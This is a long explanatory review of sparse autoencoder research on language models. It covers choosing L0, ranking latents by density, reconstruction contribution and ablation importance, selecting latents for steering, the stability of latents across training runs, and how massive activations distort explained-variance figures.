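Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing to train it alongside an unmodified copy. If the old latents had carried parts of features that the new ones now represent, the old latents' decoder directions should lose those parts. The team measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions.

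On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was by far the worst in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, when a latent for style sheets in web pages was added, an existing latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which is often used to link to style sheets, lost part of the new latent's direction. L0 had only a minor effect compared with dictionary size, at least between 5 and 200. This seems to weaken the later paper's emphasis on L0, although the test can detect only mixing with features that the 64 new latents pick up.

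Having more latents than features also causes trouble. In toy models, the autoencoder then learns duplicates, leaves some latents dead, or learns combinations, such as a "red triangle" latent alongside "red" and "triangle", according to a reply in the comments on *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post about the L0 argument.

### Why the plot would reject the correct dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the usual plot of reconstruction error against L0 for their 50-feature model, with one curve for trained autoencoders and another for the correct dictionary. The trained autoencoders had lower error at every L0 below 11, even at 1 or 2, where their latents barely resembled the true features. If someone invented a training method that found a language model's true features, a plot restricted to low L0 would lead researchers to discard it.

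Ranking dictionaries with the plot means accepting the comparison at an L0 of 5 as fair, though it may seem unfair because the correct dictionary then has to leave out more than half of the features present. Another post, *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, explains that using the plot this way assumes that lowering L0 only makes fewer latents fire. In the toy model, lowering L0 also changes what the latents represent.

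At an L0 of 11 or more, the correct dictionary reconstructs these activations perfectly, so no other dictionary can have a lower error. Others can come close, and the error then does little to distinguish them.

Setting L0 too high did less harm than setting it too low. At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder learned some mixed latents but many correct ones, while at 5 every latent was affected. Lowering L0 gradually from 20 to 11 during training produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this is because a low L0 rewards mixing, so training settles into a mixed solution that is hard to leave. A high L0 permits mixing without rewarding it in the same way.

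### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their decoder directions will resemble one another. The measure is

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

If two latents with otherwise perpendicular directions both contain the same extra feature, in amounts of 0.3 and 0.4, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. In the 50-feature model, c was lowest at an L0 of 11. When the dictionary had only 25 latents, c was lowest at about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present at once on average. The right L0 therefore depends on how many features the dictionary has room for.

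They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values. They checked the result with sparse probing, averaging over more than 100 tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes sparse probing as training a simple classifier to detect a labelled property, such as a text's language, from a small number of latents.

For Llama, c had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, c rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, just above the range where c rose sharply. For layer 12 of Gemma, c was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU. Most public autoencoders with a listed L0 have one below 100, so the paper concludes that researchers usually set L0 too low.

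JumpReLU performed better than BatchTopK at a high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. With BatchTopK at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed. The single shared threshold may have been too high for some latents and too low for others.

The evidence for an L0 of about 200 is suggestive, but c is a rough guide. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it more for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than for finding the best one, and they advise using it alongside probing where labelled data exist. Computing c also requires training a series of autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

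The proof that mixing raises c assumes that the true features are at right angles. But the true features in a language model may have similar directions, as the latents for different kinds of base64 text seem to. In that case, the correct dictionary might not have the lowest c.

### Beyond the 50-feature model

The toy model also makes every feature a fixed direction and gives most features a far higher density than typical latents have. The density matters because *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features do minimise the reconstruction loss if features become so rare that almost every activation contains at most one, provided there are enough latents and the features' directions don't overlap positively.

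This condition can fail even when every feature is rare. If a million features each occurred on one token in 5,000, the average token would have 200 of them, and an autoencoder with an L0 of 50 would have to leave most of them out. Any two of these features would seldom occur together, so a latent might gain only a little from mixing in any particular one, but the toy experiments don't show how much these small components would add up to. A language model also may not have a single true L0, because the number of features present depends on whether base64 text, for example, counts as one feature or three.

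*SynthSAEBench*, by the same two researchers, is a larger test, with 16,384 features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the activation still unexplained. They had the highest explained variance of the five designs compared, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders had poor explained variance but matched the true features best. Making features more strongly correlated raised explained variance and made the latents slightly worse at detecting features, as one would expect if autoencoders exploit correlations by mixing features.

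Like correlation, overlap between feature directions could make the two measures disagree. When the researchers increased this overlap by representing the same features in fewer dimensions, explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit even though its match to the true features got worse. Explained variance fell for every other design. Matching Pursuit's more flexible way of choosing latents apparently let it use accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

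## How are individual latents ranked by density and by contribution to reconstruction?

Density and reconstruction error can help researchers choose which dictionary to use and which of its latents to study. Bricken and colleagues used them mainly to choose between dictionaries, by comparing training runs. Researchers choose latents later, when they have, for example, a dictionary of 16,000 latents and time to examine only fifty.

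Researchers can rank latents by density without extra work, but to rank them by reconstruction error, they first have to determine how much of the reconstruction depends on each latent.

### What one latent contributes

The usual method is to set one latent to zero, leave the others as they are, and measure how much the error rises. Suppose the latent has value f and a decoder direction d of length 1, and let r = x − x̂ be the part of the activation that the full dictionary misses. Without the latent, the reconstruction loses f times d, so the missing part becomes r + fd. Its squared length is

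‖r + fd‖² = ‖r‖² + f² + 2f(d · r)

The latent's reconstruction contribution on this token is therefore f² + 2f(d · r).

In the earlier example with four latents, latents 2 and 3 fired at 0.5 and 1, and the missing part was (0.9, 0.7). Latent 3 has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so its contribution is 1 + 2 × 1.1 = 3.2. Latent 2 contributes 0.25 + 0.7 = 0.95. A contribution can also be negative. If a latent fires at 2 and d · r is −1.5, its contribution is 4 − 6 = −2, which means the latent overshoots so far that removing it lowers the error by 2.

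In designs such as TopK and JumpReLU, where only the reconstruction error trains a latent's encoder weights, the second term averages to about zero once training has settled. If the average of f(d · r) were positive, slightly larger values of f would lower the error, so training would increase them, and if it were negative, training would reduce them. A latent's average contribution is therefore about the average of f², which can be computed from a record of its values. An L1 penalty keeps these values too small, so the second term stays positive on average.

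The contributions of individual latents do not sum to the effect of removing them together. Removing latents 2 and 3 together raises the error by 4.95, but their separate contributions sum to 4.15, because their directions overlap. In an extreme case, two identical latents each supply half of a feature with a strength of 10. Removing one raises the error by 25, and removing both raises it by 100. Ranking latents one at a time therefore undervalues a feature that several latents represent together.

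### Two averages, two rankings

A latent contributes nothing on tokens where it does not fire. Its average contribution over all tokens is therefore its density multiplied by its average contribution on the tokens where it does. The two averages can produce opposite rankings, as with these three invented latents:

| Latent | Density | Average contribution when it fires | Average over all tokens |
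|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1% | 9 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.01% | 400 | 0.04 |

Latent A ranks first and C last when their contributions to reconstruction are averaged over all tokens, which is also their order by density. If each latent's contribution is averaged only over the tokens on which it fires, C ranks first and A last. A rule that discards latents with densities above 10% would remove A before anyone computed its contribution, even though A ranks first over all tokens.

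Averaging a latent's contribution to reconstruction over all tokens shows which latents are responsible for the dictionary's low error. Averaging only over the tokens where the latent fires is more useful for finding rare but distinctive properties, because the all-token average ranks a latent that contributes a great deal on one token in 10,000 below many that contribute slightly but fire often.

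In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) computed the average over firings for latents in TopK autoencoders, as one of six possible signs that a latent will reappear after retraining. They left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, because an average over few firings is unreliable. Latent C, with about 131 expected firings, would just qualify. In their dictionaries of 8,192 latents for Pythia-70M, 97% of latents fired often enough at k = 64, but only 21% did at k = 256, because most latents there were dead.

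Contributions also depend heavily on the scale of the activations. Lim and colleagues found that the range of contributions was 142 times as wide in GPT-2 small as in Pythia-70M. A threshold set in raw units for one model therefore can't be applied to another, although ranks within a dictionary can still be meaningful.

Lim and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from the first token of each passage, whose activation vector in GPT-2 is 34 times as long as the median. Contributions grow with the square of that length. In a 128-token passage where every other token had the median length, the first token would have about nine times the squared length of the other 127 combined. A latent that fires only on the first token could therefore top a ranking by contribution without responding to anything in the text. Lim and colleagues kept this token and did not test the effect of dropping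 it, so it is probably worth ranking latents by contribution both with and without it.

### Ablation importance

A latent can contribute a lot to the reconstruction but have little effect on the model's predictions. If it has an activation of 4 along a direction that later layers don't use, removing it raises the squared error by about 16 and leaves every prediction unchanged. Ablation importance measures the effect on predictions. Researchers subtract the latent's contribution, fd, from the model's activation, run the remaining layers, and record how much the next-token loss rises. The latent's importance is the average rise over a sample of text.

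Using the original activation instead of the reconstruction keeps the autoencoder's own errors out of the comparison. As with reconstruction, averaging over all tokens favours common latents, while averaging only over passages where the latent fires favours rare ones.

Exact ablation requires a separate run of the later layers for every latent. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activation. Removing the latent changes the activation by −fd, so the loss changes by approximately

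−f(d · g)

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient g for all the latents. The estimate treats the rest of the model as linear, so it can be inaccurate when the change is large.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* describes how a similar approximation fails when researchers trace effects from one autoencoder to one in the next layer. The approximation assumes that the next autoencoder keeps selecting the same latents, but in five pairs of public TopK autoencoders, setting one latent to zero changed the selection in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair, the approximation's median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Selecting the top k again from the predicted scores reduced this error to 12%.

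The method that predicted latent values better was worse than the original approximation at predicting the model's output, on a test of whether the model prefers the verb form that agrees with its subject. The test covered only one task and one pair of autoencoders, but the result suggests that the fixed selection matters more for tracing links between latents than for ranking latents by their effect on the output.

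### From a full dictionary to a short list

The steps that researchers use separately fit together into a simple procedure:

1. Measure densities on a stated sample of text and drop latents that are dead or fire too rarely to assess.
2. Set aside dense latents, often those above 10%, and decide whether the question requires them.
3. Rank the rest by reconstruction contribution or ablation importance, using the average that suits the question.
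4. Read examples from the whole range of firing strengths for the top latents, and test what happens when each is removed.

Step 1 mostly protects against bad estimates. Step 2 is a choice about what to study, because some dense latents have a clear function even when their examples look meaningless. Doing it before step 3 can also keep a few dense latents from taking up the top of an all-token ranking.

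Public tools leave much of this filtering and ranking to the user. Neuronpedia shows each latent's density on its page. One latent in a network trained on Qwen3-4B has a page even though its density, 15.864%, would fail a 10% cut-off. When a user enters a text, Neuronpedia by default lists the latents with the highest peak activations on it. If decoder directions have length 1, this is close to ranking by contribution to reconstruction on that text, because a latent with activation f contributes roughly f². A newer search also lets users filter and sort the top latents token by token.

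Circuit tracing, which follows how a model arrives at a particular output, has more explicit thresholds. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. For each prompt, they drew a graph in which the active latents are nodes and the edges are their effects on one another and on the logits. Reconstruction errors are also nodes, so a reader can see how much of the output depends on parts of the model that the latents don't explain.

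With around a hundred active latents per token, such a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ranked nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the logits and kept those responsible for about 80% of the total, then kept the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically left a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable and call them arbitrary. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* gives the same values, 0.8 and 0.98, as example settings.

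With a threshold on cumulative influence, the number of nodes kept depends on the prompt. If five nodes account for 50%, 20%, 12%, 10% and 8% of the influence, the first three are enough to pass a threshold of, for example, 80%. A prompt with more evenly spread influence would need more nodes. Density does not affect the ranking, so a rare latent can rank above a dense one. The ranking applies only to that prompt, and a latent that is crucial there may have almost no influence in another.

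### Why squared error underweights rare features

An error averaged over all tokens gives each feature a weight proportional to how often it occurs. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, propose a frequency-invariant error that gives every feature the same weight. It requires data with known features and works as follows:

1. Pair each true feature with one learned latent, choosing the pairs whose directions match best overall.
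2. For each feature, take only the inputs where it is present. Compute the squared distance between what the feature adds to the activation and what its latent adds to the reconstruction.
3. Divide the average of these distances by the average squared length of the feature's own part, so that strong and weak features count equally.
4. Average the results over all features.

Consider two features at right angles that never occur together. One has a strength of 1 and occurs on 20% of tokens, and the other has a strength of 3 and occurs on 0.1%. Two faulty dictionaries then compare like this:

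| Fault | Mean squared error | Frequency-invariant error |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the rare feature completely | 0.009 | 0.50 |
| Reconstructs the common feature at 80% strength | 0.008 | 0.02 |

The ordinary error is nearly the same for both dictionaries, though the first is missing a feature and the second is only slightly off in scale. In experiments with 32 known features, Wang and colleagues found that the frequency-invariant error tracked how well the latents matched the true features much more closely than the ordinary error did.

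Step 2 uses only inputs where the feature is present, so the new error doesn't penalize a latent that also fires on thousands of unrelated inputs. The error therefore measures something closer to sensitivity than to specificity.

Nobody can compute this error for a language model because its true features are unknown. The closest available substitute is a latent's average contribution per firing, which doesn't shrink just because the latent fires rarely. But that average covers only tokens where the latent fires, so it misses those where the latent should have fired and didn't.

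### Building the ranking into training

Some autoencoders rank their latents during training. *Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (Bertens, 2016) sorted the hidden units for each input from highest to lowest value, then rebuilt the input by adding them one at a time. Training penalised the error left after each addition, so the units with the highest values learned to remove most of the error.

Wang and colleagues gave the latents one fixed order for all inputs. They extended the Matryoshka method, which measures reconstruction error at a few cut-off points, by allowing a cut-off after every latent. They state a theorem that, under ideal conditions, the dictionary that minimizes the resulting loss lists the true features from most to least frequent.

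Learning the more frequent feature first does not always give the lower loss, because the loss depends on how much error each latent removes. Suppose feature A has a strength of 1 and occurs on 20% of tokens, while feature B has a strength of 10 and occurs on 1%. Their directions are at right angles, and they never occur together. If the first latent represents A, the remaining mean squared error is 0.01 × 10² = 1. If it represents B, the remaining error is 0.2 × 1² = 0.2, so the loss is lower with B first even though B is 20 times rarer.

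The proof assumes an ordering by frequency and doesn't show that it gives a lower loss than other orderings. In the paper's artificial data, all features had the same typical strength, so ordering them by frequency was the same as ordering them by average contribution. In a language model, the two orderings can differ widely.

### Choosing latents for steering

Steering means changing a model's activations as it generates text, to push the text towards a concept. With a sparse autoencoder, this usually involves raising the value of a latent that seems to represent the concept. Researchers often choose the latent by looking at the passages that activate it, but a latent that detects a concept may have little effect on whether the concept appears in the model's output.

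Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two abilities separately. For each latent, they multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that produces the logits and listed the 20 tokens it most promotes. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent by ten times the largest latent value on the prompt. They then took the best-ranked token from the list and calculated

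(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is how much the intervention increases this quantity. A token with a sizeable probability always ranks near the top, so in practice the score is close to that token's probability.

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Among 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. A latent in layer 8 of the smaller model that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82, but raising its activation a little had no effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and raising its activation produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

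About 60% of the latents had output scores below 0.01. Removing them raised the average number of listed tokens in the steered text by about 0.4, from a starting level between 0.5 and 0.6. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success count tokens from the same list.

AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, provides a more independent test. It combines ratings of whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. These are the scores for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

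| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a fine-tuning method | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered results with the original ones. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the stricter filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents failed the cut-off, while the other methods' averages include them. The output score is useful for avoiding latents that cannot steer, but it doesn't provide a working latent for every concept.

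To choose latents for steering, researchers can compare density between two sets of text, ranking latents by how much more often they fire on examples of the desired behaviour than on examples of its opposite. Another method ranks latents by the difference in their average values between the two sets. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared these methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. On Llama, ranking by average value made the model's text match the requested sentiment 60% of the time, compared with 47% for ranking by frequency. For avoiding toxic text, the rates were 81% and 73%. On Gemma, the two methods differed by about one percentage point.

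Adding more latents from the top of a ranking helped at first, but the benefit levelled off or reversed. Liu and colleagues also kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with a random selection from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets made this way steered better than the original top 100. This is modest evidence against the rankings, since we would expect some of these sets to do better if latents near the cut-off were about equally useful.

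Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to feature splitting, which can leave one latent for a concept near the top of the list and a similar one far down. To address this, they combine a high-ranked latent with lower-ranked ones that have similar decoder directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. This improved the average success rate in every comparison. Most gains were below two percentage points, and the largest was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for avoiding toxic text on Llama.

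## Do the highest-ranked latents reappear when training is repeated?

A ranking should pick out latents that depend on the language model rather than on chance in one training run of the autoencoder. Researchers can check this without knowing the true features. They retrain the autoencoder on the same activations from a different random initialization, then look for each latent's counterpart in the new dictionary.

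### Matching latents between two runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,041 in another, or to none. Researchers therefore compare decoder directions, and usually count a latent as shared if some decoder direction in the other run has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

Two directions are very unlikely to reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 by chance. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.04 in absolute value. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of their dictionaries, none of its directions reached 0.7 with any direction in the other dictionary. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so about half of a matched direction's squared length can be perpendicular to the direction it matches.

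Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reported that two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. They also found large differences between runs in other layers, in two other language models and with several autoencoder designs. They concluded that an autoencoder's latents are a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

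Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one so as to maximize the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign. For TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, that average was 0.80. It isn't comparable with the 30%, which is a share of latents. If three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, the average would be 0.80 and 75% of pairs would be above 0.7. If every pair had a similarity of 0.65, the average would be 0.65 and no pairs would be above 0.7.

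Latents that fired more often had closer matches:

| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity to the matched latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Nearly all the latents are in the middle three bands, where density varies about ten-thousandfold but the average similarity rises only from 0.74 to 0.89.

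Paired latents with more similar directions also tended to have more similar descriptions. A language model rated how close in meaning the automated descriptions of each pair were, and pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more latents between runs than TopK ones did, even at the same sparsity, but Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent designs. One likely reason for the difference is that Song and colleagues averaged over the whole dictionary, and their L1 autoencoder had more latents that rarely fired and contributed little to the average.

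A latent that fails to reappear may still match a real feature. In one of their artificial tests, Song and colleagues gave a dictionary 160 latents for 80 known features. The average similarity was 0.95 between features and their matched latents, but only 0.77 between runs. When there are more latents than features, each run can represent the same features with different directions.

### What 96 autoencoders had in common

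Two or three runs can show how much of a dictionary reappears, but they give little evidence about any one latent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

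On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. For what seems to be the same setting, the paper reports 52% stable and 10% unstable latents in one place, but 45% and 8% in another.

Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. To compare their contributions fairly, the team set N random stable latents to zero and, separately, 4N random unstable ones. At these average densities, the unstable set produces about 1.6 times as many firings as the stable set (4 × 0.18 = 0.72, against 0.44). Zeroing the unstable set barely changed the explained variance, while zeroing the stable set lowered it substantially. The effect on the language model's next-token loss followed the same pattern.

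The unstable latents mostly responded to spelling. Their automated descriptions mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, as in words that start with "Tro", compared with 11% for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents mentioned a "phrase" 32% of the time, compared with 4% for unstable latents. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

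Stability also distinguished a trained model from one with random weights, which automated interpretability scores had failed to do. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still got high interpretability scores.

However, a stable latent can still be wrong, because any error that lowers the training loss is likely to recur across runs. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, training at too low an L0 turned a correct dictionary into one with latents that mixed features. Repeated training would probably produce similar mixtures, so these latents would look stable.

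### Different directions in the same subspace

An unstable latent could be pure noise, or it could be one of many ways to describe something that appears in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by comparing the subspaces spanned by each run's unstable latents. The main directions from one run described another run's unstable latents nearly as well as the other run's own main directions did. This suggests that the unstable latents span largely the same subspace in each run, even though the individual latents differ.

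The region is large, though, so agreement on it is much less informative than agreement on a plane would be. By a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions effectively uses, unstable latents occupied 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. An equal number of stable latents occupied about 80%.

An artificial example shows how such instability can arise. The team built activations in 32 dimensions by combining eight of 100 features at a time. Eighty features had directions spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions almost perfectly, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two non-parallel directions are enough to describe every point in a plane, so learning the true 20 directions rather than others does little to reduce the reconstruction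 error. The team says this mechanism is sufficient to produce unstable latents but may not explain all of those in real models.

### Lower error can mean less stability

The same study compared designs on GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
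| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among the TopK dictionaries, the one with the lowest error is also the least stable. The L1 dictionary is by far the most stable but has the highest error. The trade-off isn't strict. JumpReLU explains as much variance as the best TopK dictionary and has a third as many unstable latents, although it uses more active latents.

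Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Combining runs worked better. The team pooled latents from many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable latents and explained almost as much variance as the original, but this method requires training several autoencoders first.

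*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tests a method that needs less compute, penalising the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents with a decoder match above 0.7 rose from under 10% to about 50%. But at k = 40, the penalty also left only about 1,700 of 16,384 latents alive. That makes about 850 matched latents with the penalty, compared with up to about 1,600 without it, so the number of matches may not have risen. Under a stricter test that also requires the encoder rows to match, both the share and the number of matches rose, from under 2% (at most about 330 latents) to about 35% (roughly 600).

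Their starting sharing rate of under 10% is far below the 64% that Lim and colleagues found at the same layer of the same model. The dictionaries differed in size and training, so the sharing rate depends on the whole training setup, not just the language model.

### Predicting stability from one run

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs in a single run that a latent would reappear in others. For each value of k, they trained three TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M. They labelled a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left latents with a match in only one other run unlabelled, which probably makes stability easier to predict.

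They scored each predictor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. These are the results at k = 64:

| Statistic | AUROC on its own | Loss when removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to neighbouring directions | 0.816 | 0.032 |
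| Reconstruction contribution | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Average value when firing | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder row | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation density | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |
| All six together | 0.869 | – |

Reconstruction contribution, averaged here over the tokens on which the latent fires, predicts whether a latent will reappear much better than density does. But it adds almost nothing to the other five measures, probably because a latent's contribution is close to the average of its squared value, so the average value already gives much of the same information.

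The best single predictor of whether a latent reappears is the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Lim and colleagues say that latents with high similarity lie in "dense regions", meaning that their decoder directions are close together. This is separate from activation density, which measures how often a latent fires. A latent in a dense region may fire only once in 100,000 tokens.

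They had expected the opposite result, because it seemed that every run would have to find an isolated direction but could choose among many directions in a crowded region. One possible explanation is that crowded regions represent concepts important enough for every run to give them many latents. The base64 latents, which have similar decoder directions, are an example of what such a region might look like.

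Crowding could also produce more matches by chance, since a crowded latent has more directions nearby that might pass the 0.7 threshold. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. The median correlation between a stable latent's activations and those of its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so these matches seem to be the same latent.

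A predictor trained on Pythia-70M also worked on larger Pythia models, with AUROCs of 0.846 and 0.819, close to those of predictors trained on the larger models directly. On GPT-2 small, its AUROC was 0.772 after the team rescaled each statistic to GPT-2's range. Without rescaling it was 0.414, worse than guessing, because GPT-2's much larger reconstruction contributions outweighed the other statistics.

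Single statistics were also weaker in GPT-2, where density scored 0.49 and the best one, closeness to neighbours, scored 0.70. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents in GPT-2 fire more than twice as often on average, but a minority of very frequent latents can raise an average without making density a good way to rank the rest.

### Massive activations

Reconstruction contributions in GPT-2 are large partly because a few tokens have very large activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan show how this affects which latents rank highest.

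Early MLP layers in many language models write extremely large values into a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few positions, often the first token. Later attention heads then direct much of their attention to those positions. Because of these massive activations, the first principal component can account for nearly all the variance. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, that component's share ranged from 70% in Gemma 2 9B to 99.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

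Researchers trained TopK autoencoders with k = 64 from several random starts and ranked the latents by importance, meaning the rise in next-token loss when one latent is set to zero in the reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In four other models, between 44 and 48 of the top 50 had no match.

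Latents can fail to reappear because TopK training can reconstruct one direction equally well in many ways. Suppose an activation is (100, 0, 0). A latent with the direction (1, 0, 0) can reconstruct it alone, with a value of 100. Two latents with the directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0) can also reconstruct it, each with a value of 100, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). All three reconstructions are perfect, but each latent in the first pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each latent in the second pair, far below the threshold for a match.

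This arrangement also makes each latent look important. If we remove (0.5, 0.87, 0), the reconstruction becomes (50, −87, 0). It has lost half of the large component and gained a spurious −87 that the removed latent used to cancel. The squared error is about 10,000, the same as if we had removed both latents.

Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents, and at most 2.6% of the tiles reappeared in another run. To test whether the broken cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lies outside the first principal component. In four models, this reproduced 88–100% of the rise in loss.

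Five of the ten dictionaries also had at least one latent that pointed almost exactly along the component, and these latents reappeared in every run. Sun and colleagues found their dense pair on this component in Gemma 2 2B, one of the two models where tiling matters least.

### How 99.96% explained can leave a third unexplained

Massive activations also distort reconstruction error. Let w be the first principal component's share of the variance. The fraction of variance unexplained is then a weighted average:

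FVU = w × (FVU along the component) + (1 − w) × (FVU everywhere else)

The autoencoder reconstructs the component almost perfectly, because errors there are so costly. The first term is therefore close to zero, which leaves

FVU everywhere else ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In Qwen 2.5 7B, a single direction holds 99.888% of the variance (w), so one number per token would explain that much without a sparse autoencoder. The dictionary explains 99.96% of the total variance, which gives an FVU of 0.037% by the usual measure. However, it fails to explain 33% of the variance outside that direction (0.00037 / 0.00112 = 0.33), an error about 890 times the overall FVU.

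The understatement was about 32-fold in GPT-2 and 3-fold in Gemma 2 9B. The formula was accurate to within 0.2% in every model where the researchers measured it.

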